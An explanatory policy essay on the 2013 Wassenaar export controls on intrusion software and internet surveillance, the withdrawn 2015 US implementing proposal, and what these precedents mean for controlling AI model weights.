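# The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software as a precedent for controlling AI model weights

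## How export controls work and what model weights are

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, added hacking tools to its list, and its members then spent years arguing over the wording. Some AI models can now find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and anyone who holds such a model can copy it as a file. Can the same states agree to control these models?

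An export control is a legal duty to get a government licence before sending a particular item abroad. Most of the difficult cases concern dual-use items, which are goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military or security uses. Banning all trade in them would hurt a country's own industry, so officials write lists that describe the worrying items in technical terms, and exporters check their products against the lists.

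### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Arrangement replaced a Cold War body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile of the regime by the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that 17 states, most of them NATO members, ran COCOM from 1950 to March 1994 to keep sensitive goods away from communist countries. After the Cold War, its members closed it and negotiated a successor with some of their former adversaries. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) record that Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia joined at a meeting in September 1995, and that 33 founding states gave final approval in July 1996. Under the founding text, the Arrangement aims to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and of the goods that help make them, and is not directed against any state.

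The Wassenaar Arrangement now has 42 members, listed in its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Russia, Ukraine and every EU country except Cyprus. China and Israel are not members.

Members agree on two lists, a Munitions List for arms and a Dual-Use List for all other controlled items. The Dual-Use List has nine categories, from special materials to aerospace, and members report more closely on items marked as sensitive or very sensitive. Government experts review the entries each year, and a plenary meeting in Vienna, usually in December, adopts the changes. In 2025, for example, members revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and dropped certain temperature sensors that no longer had military significance.

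Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, all members must agree before they take any decision, including a change to the control lists or the admission of a new member. A single state can therefore block a new control, or the repair or removal of a badly worded one. Russia has used this power to block updates since 2022, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Routine changes, like those of 2025, still get through.

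The Wassenaar Arrangement also relies on national discretion. It is not a treaty and has no means of enforcement. Members undertake to control the items on its lists, but the founding text says the decision to allow or refuse a sale is the "sole responsibility" of each state. If Germany refuses a licence, Italy may still grant one for the same sale. When a state approves a sale of sensitive items that another member refused within the past three years, its only obligation is to tell the other members within 60 days. Russia and Ukraine entered a footnote describing the dual-use list as a reference list to help in choosing what to control.

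The agreed text has legal force only where a government writes it into its own law. In the EU, it appears in the European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025), an annex that binds all member states directly and combines the Wassenaar entries with those of the nuclear, missile and chemical regimes. The UK government publishes its own consolidated list, the *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025). In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List under the Export Administration Regulations. Start dates differ from state to state, as the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page notes, and a control agreed in Vienna may take effect in one country years before another.

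### How an entry is built

Each item on the Dual-Use List has a code. In 4.D.4, the 4 stands for computers and the D for software. The other letters are A for equipment, B for testing and production equipment, C for materials and E for technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) has three entries for hacking tools. They concern "intrusion software", roughly software built to get past a device's defences and then take data or run outside instructions. Entry 4.A.5 covers equipment for generating, steering or delivering it, 4.D.4 covers programs that do the same, and 4.E.1.c covers technology for developing it.

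The list controls equipment, software and technology separately because a seller can provide the same ability as a finished appliance, a program the customer installs, or lessons in how to write one. It defines "technology" as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. This includes training and consulting as well as documents, so a week of instruction can be an export.

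Many entries cover only items that are "specially designed" for the controlled purpose. 4.A.5 doesn't cover an ordinary laptop, even though it can run an attack, because nobody designed it for that. The entry can cover a console built to control hacked phones. The 2022 list doesn't define "specially designed", although it has a long glossary, so states interpret the phrase themselves. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*, an item meets the test if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance or function that the entry describes. The bureau's *Specially Designed FAQs* call the method "catch and release" because a broad first test catches an item and a set of exclusions may then release it.

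Controls on technology cover only the know-how "required" for the controlled function, meaning the portion that is peculiarly responsible for it. A programming textbook would fail this test because it helps people write any kind of software, including spyware. Know-how that passes the test stays controlled even when a company also uses it for a harmless product.

Both tests are hard to apply to a general AI model. Developers train such a model on all kinds of code, and as it learns to write software it also learns to attack it. In a 2026 paper, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI suggests judging intention from how the developer selected and labelled the training data, which can work for a model made for one military customer. SIPRI acknowledges that many models are meant for wide use and still end up in sensitive systems, and that controlling all transfers of such models would cause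 "serious disruption" to AI development and trade. It also finds that states already decide for themselves how strictly to apply "specially designed" to software. Two governments acting in good faith could therefore disagree about whether the same entry covers a particular model.

Wassenaar members also do not control software or technology "in the public domain", which they define as made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", even if it is copyrighted. US law has a similar exclusion for published material. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists putting a document in an open library, handing it out at a public conference and posting it on a website that anyone can visit as ways to publish it. The Wassenaar members also exempt basic scientific research and most software that shops sell from stock for customers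 to install themselves. These exemptions are practical because a licence requirement cannot undo the release of something anyone can already download. Without the public-domain exclusion, much of science and open-source programming would need permission to cross a border.

Items that are not on a control list can also need an export licence. Under catch-all controls, governments consider the buyer and the purpose, so an unlisted program needs a licence if it is bound for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons project.

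### Exports that no customs officer sees

Unlike a crate, which passes through a port, software and know-how usually leave a country by email, upload or conversation. Officials call these intangible transfers. SIPRI notes that authorities see far less of them than of physical shipments and must rely on methods such as audits with digital forensics to prove a violation. In practice the system depends on exporters knowing the rules and policing themselves, and some researchers do not realise that they are exporters.

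US law also treats some disclosures within the country as exports, known as deemed exports. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer in its Texas office, the law treats this as an export to India. Letting the engineer inspect the material or explaining it aloud is enough. The relevant country is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not apply to naturalised US citizens or US permanent residents, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* page explains, and it excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A new technology control therefore also limits which employees may open which files at a company with international staff.

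### Why defenders send attack code abroad

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make a program do something its owner never intended. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not fixed, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

Attackers and defenders handle the same material. Suppose a researcher in Poland finds a flaw in a router designed in Taiwan. She sends the maker a working exploit so that its engineers can confirm the flaw and test their repair. The engineers may bring in a contractor in India, and emergency response teams in several countries need enough detail to recognise attacks already under way. Each of these messages carries technical information about breaking into a device across a border. If each required an export licence, the routers would stay vulnerable while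 officials reviewed the applications. The Wassenaar glossary's term for this work is "vulnerability disclosure", which covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it and analysing it with them.

The text of the exploit is the same whether its sender means to fix the router or break into it, so a control on hacking tools has to separate the two cases by something else, such as the recipient or the purpose.

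### Model weights

A current AI model consists of an architecture, which is the plan of the calculation, and weights, which are the numbers the calculation uses. The architecture is often public. Computers set the weights during training by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the model's errors. SIPRI describes the weights as essentially the "knowledge" of the model. Training can take a huge amount of computing, but copying the finished weights takes almost none. At two bytes per weight, a model with 500 billion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

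Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model without the developer knowing. They can also retrain it, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Some developers accept this and release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Others offer hosted access, in which the weights stay on the provider's machines and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. A host can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts, but a developer can do none of this when someone runs a downloaded copy.

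SIPRI thinks that model weights could count as either software or technology under export controls. Wassenaar's glossary defines software as programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions, which hardly describes a table of numbers. Its examples of technical data include "models", alongside blueprints and diagrams, but technology is supposed to be information for making or using a product, and weights look more like the product itself. The control list mentions weights once, under "neural computers" in entry 4.A.4, but that entry covers hardware that can adjust the weights of its connections, not files. When US officials wrote an entry for model weights, 4E091, they classified them as technology. This matters because the deemed-export rule covers all controlled technology but only some forms of software.

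### One file, three events

Suppose a company in California has model weights that are on the US control list, and exporting them to most destinations requires a licence. The company's legal obligations depend on how foreigners come to use the model.

If an employee sends the file to a partner in another country, by email or download link, that is an export, because the BIS rules cover any transmission out of the United States "in any manner". The company needs a licence before the file is sent. Sending a file under strong end-to-end encryption does not count as an export, provided the company does not deliberately store it in a country on a US list of arms-embargoed and similar destinations. The company could therefore keep an encrypted backup in a foreign data centre without exporting anything. Knowingly giving the partner the key to open the file would need the same permission as sending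 the weights.

If the company instead posts the file on a public website for anyone to take and pass on, it has published the weights, and under the general rule they are no longer subject to the regulations. The same partner can then download the file without a licence, and so can everyone else, including buyers whom BIS would have refused. The exclusion for published material therefore produces an uncomfortable result for a control meant to stop something dangerous from spreading. However, US rules withhold the exclusion from some encryption software, and from files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can turn directly into a gun. Withholding it from weights too would be a policy choice, and would do little once many people had downloaded them.

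Finally, the company keeps the weights in California and lets foreigners query the model. Under the BIS rules, technology is "released" when a foreign person's inspection reveals it or when someone passes it on in speech or writing, and a customer who reads an answer learns nothing about the value of any weight. On a plain reading, then, the company has not exported the weights, although the customer gets much of their practical benefit. Whether US law can still reach hosted access became a matter of legal dispute in 2026. The answers need a separate check, because if the model writes a complete attack tool and the company sends it to a customer abroad, that tool may fall under a control of its own, such as the national version of 4.D.4.

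## The 2013 Wassenaar controls on intrusion software and internet surveillance

In 2013, the Wassenaar members added hacking tools to their export control list after evidence emerged that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against their critics. They also added systems for monitoring a country's internet traffic. Security researchers fought the hacking-tool entries for years but paid much less attention to the internet-monitoring entry, largely because of how the drafters had worded them.

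### What the Arab uprisings brought to light

After governments fell in the Arab uprisings of 2011, outsiders read some of their files and learned that companies in North America and Europe had supplied the security services of countries such as Muammar Gaddafi's Libya (Maurer, *Internet Freedom and Export Controls*, 2016). Also in 2011, the Wall Street Journal published a catalogue of the surveillance industry.

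Gamma International, based in the UK and Germany, sold one of the best-known products, the spyware program FinSpy. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Government ramps up controls on FinSpy surveillance software* (2012) describes promotional videos in which FinSpy gets onto a target's computer or phone through a fake software update or a USB stick. The customer could then read the target's email, follow Skype and phone conversations and search files. Gamma marketed FinSpy to police forces, but reporters and privacy groups found evidence that Bahrain was using it against dissidents, according to Export Law Blog, a site about US export rules.

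British officials had no control list entry that fitted FinSpy. According to Privacy International's *HM Revenue & Customs must now investigate Gamma International*, no British surveillance product was under export control when the campaign group wrote to the government in July 2012. The government then controlled FinSpy through its encryption. Encryption software was already on the EU list, so Gamma needed a licence to sell FinSpy outside Europe. This was a weak basis for a control. The researcher Collin Anderson and several rights groups pointed out in *Recommendations for the Implementation of the 2013 Wassenaar Arrangement Changes* (2014) that Gamma might have escaped it by changing the length of its encryption keys or removing the encryption.

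Other companies sold equipment for watching whole networks. The French firm Amesys supplied Libya, and the Italian firm Area SpA signed a contract to provide a monitoring system to Syria's state telecommunications company. Maurer notes that critics singled out the British and French governments for allowing exports to authoritarian customers, and each responded with a proposal to the other Wassenaar members.

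### Two proposals and a consensus of 41 states

The UK proposed the text on intrusion software and France the text on internet surveillance, according to Export Law Blog's *More Details Emerge on Multilateral Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2013). Officials from both countries later explained their aims in the Wassenaar Arrangement's slides *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). John King, a British export control official, cited cyber attacks by criminals and states, and companies that turned software flaws and hiding techniques into toolkits for sale. He acknowledged that police forces use such toolkits lawfully. Emmanuel Vandemergel, for France, argued that a government able to sort internet traffic by ethnicity, religion or politics could map a whole society and use the map for repression. He added that the same ability could strengthen a government's military.

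Both governments presented a human rights problem as a security problem too, which suited the Arrangement's founding purpose of international security. Maurer says the additions set a precedent by bringing human rights into the Arrangement, although members had added equipment for intercepting mobile phone traffic to the control list a year earlier.

All 41 members at the time, including Russia, agreed to the new entries, which the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) dates to 4 December 2013. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, argue that the Arrangement's voluntary character often makes it politically easy to add new technologies. They also criticise the members for amending the list without much prior public discussion. The security researchers who later objected had had little chance to test the wording against their own work.

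### The definition of intrusion software

The British text depends on a definition with two conditions, and a program must meet both.

One condition is that someone "specially designed or modified" the program either to avoid detection by "monitoring tools" or to defeat "protective countermeasures" on a computer or other network-capable device, which includes phones and smart meters. Monitoring tools are products that monitor activity on a device, such as antivirus programs, firewalls and intrusion detection systems. Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, and the Wassenaar Arrangement gives three examples. Data Execution Prevention stops a computer from running instructions stored in memory meant for data. Address Space Layout Randomisation moves the parts of a program around in memory so that an attacker cannot predict where they are. Sandboxing confines a program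 so that it cannot reach the rest of the device.

The other condition is that the program, once there, either takes or changes data on the device or modifies the "standard execution path" of another program so that the other program runs instructions from outside. Software normally follows the steps its author wrote, but an attacker can sometimes change that path by feeding it a malformed file that makes it jump to steps the attacker wrote.

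FinSpy meets both conditions, since it hides from antivirus programs and copies out the target's messages. But much other software meets them too. Modern operating systems use all of the listed countermeasures, so an exploit that takes over a program usually has to defeat at least one of them, and its purpose is to run outside instructions. Jailbreaking software, which people use to remove a manufacturer's restrictions from their own phones, also fits the definition, which does not depend on consent or malice. Anderson and the rights groups asked the US government to limit the term to "non-consensual, second-party surveillance", which would have excluded both the phone's owner and a tester whom a company hires to attack its own network.

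The definition also sets no numerical threshold, whereas most computer entries on the Wassenaar list depend on measured performance. In the same 2013 update, for example, the members raised the threshold for controlled computers from 3 to 8 weighted teraflops, a measure of calculating speed. An engineer can calculate that figure for a given machine, but deciding whether someone designed a program to avoid detection takes judgment, and engineers may disagree.

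The drafters explicitly excluded three kinds of tools that security researchers rely on: hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine; debuggers, which let a programmer halt a running program and alter it; and reverse engineering tools, which help people work out what a program does without its source code. The definition also excludes digital rights management software, which limits the copying of films and games, and software that a manufacturer, administrator or user installs to track or recover a device, such as a program for finding a stolen laptop. In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, Anderson doubts that spyware vendors could pass their products off as asset tracking, because an owner who tracks a device has no need to evade its antivirus program. The exclusions do not mention exploits or tools for authorised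 break-ins.

Early readers weren't sure how much the definition covered. Export Law Blog thought it was broad enough to cover most malware, and wondered whether it might also cover antivirus programs, since these defeat the defences of the malware they remove. The full text probably doesn't cover antivirus programs, because it lists them among the monitoring tools that intrusion software evades.

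### What the three entries control

None of the entries controls intrusion software itself. King's slides say this is because each instance of such software is different, and because a control on it could turn any infected device into a potential export violation. For example, a spyware victim who took an infected phone abroad would have been exporting the spyware.

The members therefore controlled the things around it:

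| Entry | What it covers | Link to intrusion software |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems, equipment and their components | Specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it |
| 4.D.4 | Software | The same |
| 4.E.1.c | Technology, meaning specific technical information or assistance | For its "development" |

Anderson used leaked catalogues and manuals from FinFisher, the business that grew out of Gamma's product line, and Hacking Team, an Italian competitor, to work out which real products the entries cover. The spy programs that run on a target's phone or computer are intrusion software, so the entries do not cover them, even though customers pay for them by the copy. The entries do cover the console on which an officer sets up an infection and reads the results. They also cover FinFly Web, a program for building fake websites that offer the target a fake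 update, and FinFly ISP, a machine that sits inside an internet provider and inserts spyware into files as people download them. In Turkmenistan, FinFly ISP gave the authorities access to all the country's international internet traffic.

This arrangement works well for that kind of spyware because a police force can do little with a spy program without its console and server. Anderson also points out that customers depend on the vendor for updates and repairs, sometimes for years, so the vendor is well placed to notice if its system has moved to another country.

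The word "generation" is harder to interpret. A spyware console generates intrusion software when it builds a copy for a new target, but programmers also use general development tools to write attack code. The US digital-rights group EFF (2015) and others asked for guidance that would exempt certain development tools from this part of the control. An AI model that writes exploits on request also generates intrusion software in the ordinary sense, though a general-purpose model may not meet the "specially designed" test.

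Entry 4.E.1.c caused the most trouble. It covers technology for the "development" of intrusion software itself, rather than of a console or server used with it, so it is as broad as the definition of intrusion software. The Wassenaar members define "development" as everything before serial production, including design research and the testing of prototypes. The entry also lacks the word "required", the usual limit on technology controls, although a general note elsewhere in the list may supply it. Oddly, a company can send a finished spy program abroad without a licence under these entries, but may need one to explain how to write it.

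Controlling know-how made sense because spyware companies sell a lot of it. When Gamma and a partner, Dreamlab Technologies, negotiated a FinFly ISP installation in Oman in 2010, the contract included 45 billable days of work such as network analysis, installation and training. Anderson wanted officials to concentrate on this sort of consulting and leave research alone. He reads the technology control as covering only development, so that training users and supporting them after the sale would need no licence. That reading seems too generous to the vendors, because an older neighbouring entry, 4.E.1.a, covers technology for the use of any listed computer equipment or software, which from 2013 included spyware consoles. Training beyond the minimum needed to install and run an approved system would probably fall under that entry.

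### Four items under the text

The EU made the entries law through *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 1382/2014* (2014). The European Commission adopted the regulation on 22 October 2014 and published it on 30 December, and it took effect in every member state the next day, almost thirteen months after the Wassenaar decision. It repeated the Wassenaar definition, exclusions and technical notes, so exporters still had to work out how the controls applied to them. British exporters got official guidance only in 2015, and it was not legally binding. The University of Cambridge (2015) told its researchers about the guidance on 18 September that year. In the guidance, the UK's Export Control Organisation cited human rights and national security as the reasons for the controls and said it did not want to inhibit security research, according to iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software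 export controls*.

The controls clearly cover a spyware vendor's command server, such as Hacking Team's, which gathers data from infected devices and passes it to the customer. The program on those devices is intrusion software because the company built it to evade antivirus tools and it extracts data. The server communicates with that program, so it falls under 4.A.5 if Hacking Team ships a machine and under 4.D.4 if it ships software for the customer to install. The exemption for retail software sold from stock does not apply, since the company sold only to governments and its customers needed a lot of support. King's slides list malware toolkits for law enforcement as controlled, and Anderson agrees.

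That exemption does free cruder spyware from control. Blackshades was sold openly for $40, while FinFisher cost at least €1,170 per target device. Attackers with links to governments have used Blackshades and a similar program, DarkComet, against dissidents. Anderson reads the exemption as covering both programs, because anyone could buy or download them.

Companies hire testers to break into their networks to find out how well they resist attack. A commercial penetration-testing suite gives these testers a console for building attack programs, getting them past antivirus tools and controlling the machines they run on. The attack programs are intrusion software, and the console meets the terms of 4.D.4 because it generates, delivers and operates them. King's slides list penetration-testing software among the controlled items, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) read the entries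 the same way when it drafted US rules.

Such a suite is exempt only if the vendor sells it to anyone who wants it and customers can install it without much help. Some vendors sell only to security professionals, to keep their tools away from criminals, and so risk losing the exemption. The rule therefore favours less careful vendors. Tom Cross, chief technology officer of the security company Drawbridge Networks, complained that under the British guidance a firm would need a licence even to send such a tool to its own staff in another country.

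Anderson would separate testing tools from spyware systems by how closely a product is tied to a spy program, how the vendor advertises it and whether it has a real defensive use. These are sensible criteria for a licensing officer, but none of them is in the wording of 4.D.4. The drafters' own accounts also differ slightly. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reports that officials who worked on the text told the campaigners they had never meant to catch legitimate security research tools. That is hard to reconcile with King's slides, unless the officials meant only tools that researchers make for themselves, not products for sale.

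Drafters and critics disagreed most about bug reports. Suppose the researcher in Poland sends the Taiwanese router maker a working exploit and an explanation of it. If the exploit defeats a countermeasure and runs instructions supplied from outside, it meets the definition of intrusion software, which no entry controls. But the explanation contains information that someone could use to develop intrusion software, and 4.E.1.c covers such information. She could escape the control by publishing everything, but that is the most damaging form of disclosure, because every attacker would have the flaw before the maker had a repair.

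King's slides list "bug bounty reports", for which companies pay outside researchers, and samples of malware as not controlled. Anderson reaches the same conclusion. He argues that finding and exploiting a flaw is a separate activity from developing intrusion software, even when the finder sells the result, and that the drafters meant to control the systems that deliver and manage spyware. Yet he concedes that a demonstration exploit may escape a sandbox and run externally provided instructions, which comes very close to the definition, and he urges officials not to read the text that way. His argument about the drafters' intent is convincing, but a researcher could still face penalties if an official reads the words literally.

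The British guidance of 2015 confirmed some of that worry. By Cross's account, it treated vulnerability research as controlled if it explained how to defeat countermeasures and run externally supplied instructions. The Export Control Organisation suggested that a description of running such instructions would probably be exempt only if it went no further than launching a calculator. Researchers often use the Windows calculator to prove that an exploit works, because opening it does no harm. Cross objected that launching the calculator already means running externally supplied instructions, and that no clear line separates this from an attack, since an attacker can use the same flaw to run any code.

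Licensing delays were another problem. The Export Control Organisation aimed to decide most applications within 20 days and 99 per cent within 60, while new zero-days were appearing every week. Cross feared that antivirus companies would face similar delays in exchanging malware samples across borders. In July 2015 a British researcher left details of exploits out of an academic paper for fear of breaking the rules. Critics had predicted this effect, though one case does not show how common it was.

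An open-source hacking tool is a simpler case. Metasploit does much the same job as a commercial testing suite, but anyone can download its code, so the public-domain exclusion exempts it however well it fits the rest of 4.D.4. King and Anderson agree on this. The exemption depends entirely on publication, regardless of how dangerous the tool is. FinFisher based its product FinTrack on BackTrack, a free set of security tools. The exemption also doesn't cover code that developers plan to publish but haven't yet. If a volunteer in Germany emails a half-finished program for delivering exploits to a fellow developer in Brazil, they may need a licence until they release it.

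### The entry on internet surveillance

The French entry, 5.A.1.j, covers systems that watch the traffic of a whole network, and it has far more conditions. A system must do all of the following on a "carrier class" network, for which the list gives a national internet backbone as an example:

- analyse traffic at the application layer, where the content of emails, calls and web pages is visible
- extract selected content and metadata, meaning details such as who contacted whom and when
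- index what it has extracted

Its maker must also have specially designed it for both of these tasks:

- searching by "hard selectors", which are details tied to a person, such as a name, email address or phone number
- mapping the relationships of a person or a group

The entry covers only systems that have all of these features. The members also exempted systems specially designed for marketing or for managing a network's quality of service.

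Few people outside the surveillance industry build anything that meets the whole list, which largely explains why the entry drew so little protest. A researcher looking for flaws in a router, for example, has no reason to map the social networks of its users. According to Vandemergel's slides, the hard-selector condition helps to separate surveillance systems from cyber defence equipment, which also inspects traffic but looks for attacks. Anderson still found some overlap. Companies such as Narus and Glimmerglass sold similar technology to private firms for detecting intruders, and he thought it would still need a licence. But these were a handful of specialised vendors with lawyers, selling mainly to governments and telephone companies, whereas the intrusion software entries affected thousands of people who had never thought of themselves as exporters.

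Vandemergel also told his audience that the new entry "only controls unlawful interception", but none of its conditions refers to lawfulness. The entry covers the same system whether a court has approved its use or a secret police force runs it illegally. A licensing officer has to consider that difference when deciding whether to allow the sale.

The few complaints came mostly from people who wanted a stronger control. Anderson and the rights groups warned in 2014 that vendors might pass off surveillance equipment as a tool for managing network quality, since governments had often used such tools to disrupt or monitor traffic. The list also does not define "carrier class", which could matter because the Syrian authorities had combined devices made for smaller networks to cover a large one.

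The relationship-mapping condition excludes the most products, including most deep packet inspection equipment, which reads the content of traffic as it passes. Among the excluded products are some from Blue Coat that had caused scandals when they turned up in repressive countries. Anderson tested the entry on the system that Area SpA was to supply to Syria. Probes from the French company Qosmos would collect the traffic, software from the German company Utimaco would store it, and Area's own MCR Studio would work out who was connected to whom. Only MCR Studio appears to meet the conditions. Anderson doubts that the entry would have covered any of the installation without MCR Studio, and the customer could have looked for that function elsewhere. Utimaco already suggested in its brochure that customers export the data to a separate analysis program made by IBM.

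## The 2015 US proposal and its withdrawal

The EU's version of the 2013 entries took effect at the end of 2014, before the United States had written its own. BIS usually turns Wassenaar changes into US law by issuing a final rule without first asking for public comment. But while drafting this one, its staff began to suspect that the control on know-how reached much further than BIS and its industry advisers had understood. Kevin Wolf (2016), the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that BIS feared serious harm to the cyber defences of the government and private companies. BIS therefore took the "unprecedented step" of publishing only a proposal, and gave the public 60 days to comment.

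### A licence for every country except Canada

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposal, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), on 20 May 2015. It classed the hacking tools, the know-how for developing intrusion software and the internet surveillance systems as "cybersecurity items". Exporters would have needed a licence to send any of them to any country except Canada. The same requirement would have applied to moving an item from one foreign country to another, or transferring it to a new user within a foreign country.

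Most US export controls have licence exceptions, which let a company export a listed item without applying for a licence if the export meets certain conditions. One exception covers many sales to allied countries, and another covers software on general sale. BIS proposed removing almost all of these exceptions for cybersecurity items, keeping little more than the one for exports to the US government or on its behalf. It later confirmed that a US company would need a licence even to send a controlled testing tool to its own office abroad.

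BIS expected to make up for this by granting broad licences for certain types of customers and destinations. It also announced how it would decide on applications. It would look favourably on exports to:

- US companies and their subsidiaries, outside the countries that US rules list as security concerns or sponsors of terrorism
- "foreign commercial partners" in allied countries, meaning private customers who have a contract with the US exporter and a business need for its confidential information
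- the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK

Under the proposal, the Commerce Department would decide other license applications case by case, with human rights among the considerations. But it would presumptively deny a license for any item that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities", apparently even if the customer was the British government. A rootkit is software that hides deep in a computer's operating system to let an intruder keep control. Professional security testers want tools that can run the newest exploits, so this policy threatened ordinary testing products as well as spyware.

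The proposal would have required applicants to describe a product's functions and user interfaces, and to name the maker, part number and version of any outside component that supplied the controlled functions. For a tool related to intrusion software, applicants would also have had to explain how the design ruled out rootkit and zero-day functions, or state that the tool had them. BIS could then have asked for the relevant source code. If the product used encryption, as most do, the company would first have had to complete a separate encryption review.

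BIS acknowledged in the proposal that it did not know what effect the rule would have. It asked companies how many more licences they would need and whether the rule would hinder legitimate vulnerability research.

### What BIS copied and what it added

Much of what critics disliked came from the Wassenaar list. BIS copied the list's definition of intrusion software, including the exclusions, and its descriptions of the controlled tools. BIS made the technology entry slightly narrower than the list's by adding the usual limiting word, "required".

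The proposal's most important change to the Wassenaar text was to remove the exemption for retail software. BIS reasoned that US rules already denied this exemption to much encryption software, and that most hacking tools contain encryption. The British officials behind the Wassenaar text had counted on the exemption. They told Privacy International that almost all software for penetration testers was open source or on unrestricted sale, so the general exemptions would cover it. Under the US version, only the open-source software would have stayed exempt. BIS was also wrong to assume that encryption rules already covered these products. In *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce*, written jointly with five rights groups, Anderson (2015) pointed to tools for developing exploits that contained no encryption.

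BIS also added its own presumption against zero-day and rootkit capabilities. Neither term appears in the Wassenaar entries, and BIS did not define them. The deemed-export rule came from general US law, and BIS offered no exception to it.

BIS tried to close a gap in the Wassenaar entry on internet surveillance. The entry required a long list of features, so a vendor could avoid it by selling the parts of a system separately. BIS warned that a company would break the law if it sold a part knowing that the buyer would combine it with others into a controlled system. Few people objected to the surveillance half of the proposal. Privacy International wanted it to go further and cover monitoring centres for communications that do not travel over the internet.

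### One bug report, step by step

The proposal drew questions immediately, and BIS published answers to 32 of them on its website. Sergey Bratus (2015), a computer security researcher at Dartmouth College, quoted many of the answers in a critical comment to BIS. The answers show how the rule would have applied to an ordinary bug report.

Suppose a researcher at a small security company in Ohio finds a flaw in an electronic lock made by a German company. She discusses it with a colleague in the same office, an Indian citizen on a work visa, and then reports it to the manufacturer.

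| What the researcher does | Would she need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Searches for the flaw and works out its cause | No |
| Tells her colleague what the flaw is and what causes it | No |
| Shows her colleague how to build an exploit that reliably beats the lock's defences | Yes, as a deemed export to India, unless the information is public |
| Sends the German company her exploit code | No |
| Sends the company a private explanation of how she developed the exploit | Possibly |
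| Sends the same explanation on the understanding that it will become public | No |
| Sends the company the unpublished toolkit she used to generate the exploit | Yes, and BIS might well refuse |

BIS did not regard research itself as an export. It also left uncontrolled any information about how to find a flaw, what causes it and how a program reacts to different inputs. The proposal would have controlled information for developing, testing or refining intrusion software, such as the data needed for an exploit that can "reliably and predictably defeat protective countermeasures and extract information". The two colleagues in the Ohio office could easily move from uncontrolled to controlled information in a single conversation.

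Bratus argued that BIS had drawn this line in the worst possible place. Manufacturers give low priority to flaws that their existing defences already stop. They most need to hear about flaws that an attacker can still exploit reliably, which is the information BIS meant to control. Anderson and the rights groups gave the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in 2014. At first nobody knew whether an attacker could use it to steal a server's secret keys. The internet company Cloudflare and others challenged researchers to try, and the researchers succeeded. That exchange was public and so exempt, but companies often do the same work in private.

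The researcher could send her exploit code to the German manufacturer freely because BIS, like the Wassenaar members, did not control intrusion software itself. But BIS said that information accompanying the code "may be" controlled technology. Bratus argued that this would force the manufacturer to work out again what the researcher already knew. If its engineers failed to understand the general problem, they might issue a patch that stopped her particular exploit but left similar ones working. Anderson and the rights groups thought it futile to control the explanation while releasing the exploit, since a skilled engineer can usually learn the technique from the code.

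The researcher could have avoided the licence by agreeing to publication, but manufacturers of industrial equipment often can't repair a flaw quickly and may prefer to keep the details secret. It is also unclear whether she would have qualified for favourable treatment, because a "foreign commercial partner" had to have a contract with the US exporter, and she would have had none with a manufacturer she contacted unprompted about a bug. BIS would have decided her application case by case.

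BIS answered that the toolkit, as a product designed to generate intrusion software, needed a licence regardless of who received it. If the toolkit included a zero-day exploit, BIS would presume the toolkit was "offensive by design". Yet the exploit she had just sent was also a zero-day, and it needed no licence. BIS said it expected few applications, if any, for products with zero-day capabilities. That expectation would make sense for spyware vendors, but less so for people whose job is to find new flaws.

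### What researchers and companies objected to

BIS received 264 comments, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Wassenaar* (2017), the record of a January 2016 hearing. Wolf described nearly all of them as negative. He also noticed that security researchers and export officials had understood the same words differently from the start.

Many researchers worried that the rule would catch defensive tools. Antivirus companies run captured malware inside a sealed environment and interact with it to see what it does. Bratus pointed out that these environments are specially designed to communicate with intrusion software and so fall under the entry. Cisco had recently released a program that used a flaw in the TeslaCrypt ransomware to recover victims' files, and the program itself fitted the definition of intrusion software. BIS had said it knew of no defensive products the rule would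 catch other than penetration-testing tools, and had asked the public for examples.

Bratus also raised the case of programs that automatically search for flaws and prove each one by generating a working exploit. Academic groups and companies were developing them in 2015, often under confidentiality agreements that ruled out publication. These programs generate intrusion software by design, though their users want to repair their own products.

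The terms BIS had added, "zero-day" and "rootkit", caused a separate argument. Some researchers call a flaw a zero-day until someone publishes it, and others until someone fixes it. Bratus compared deciding whether a flaw is a zero-day to judging novelty in science, which reviewers often get wrong. Kaspersky's antivirus software had itself used rootkit techniques, because security programs, like rootkits, have to monitor the operating system from within.

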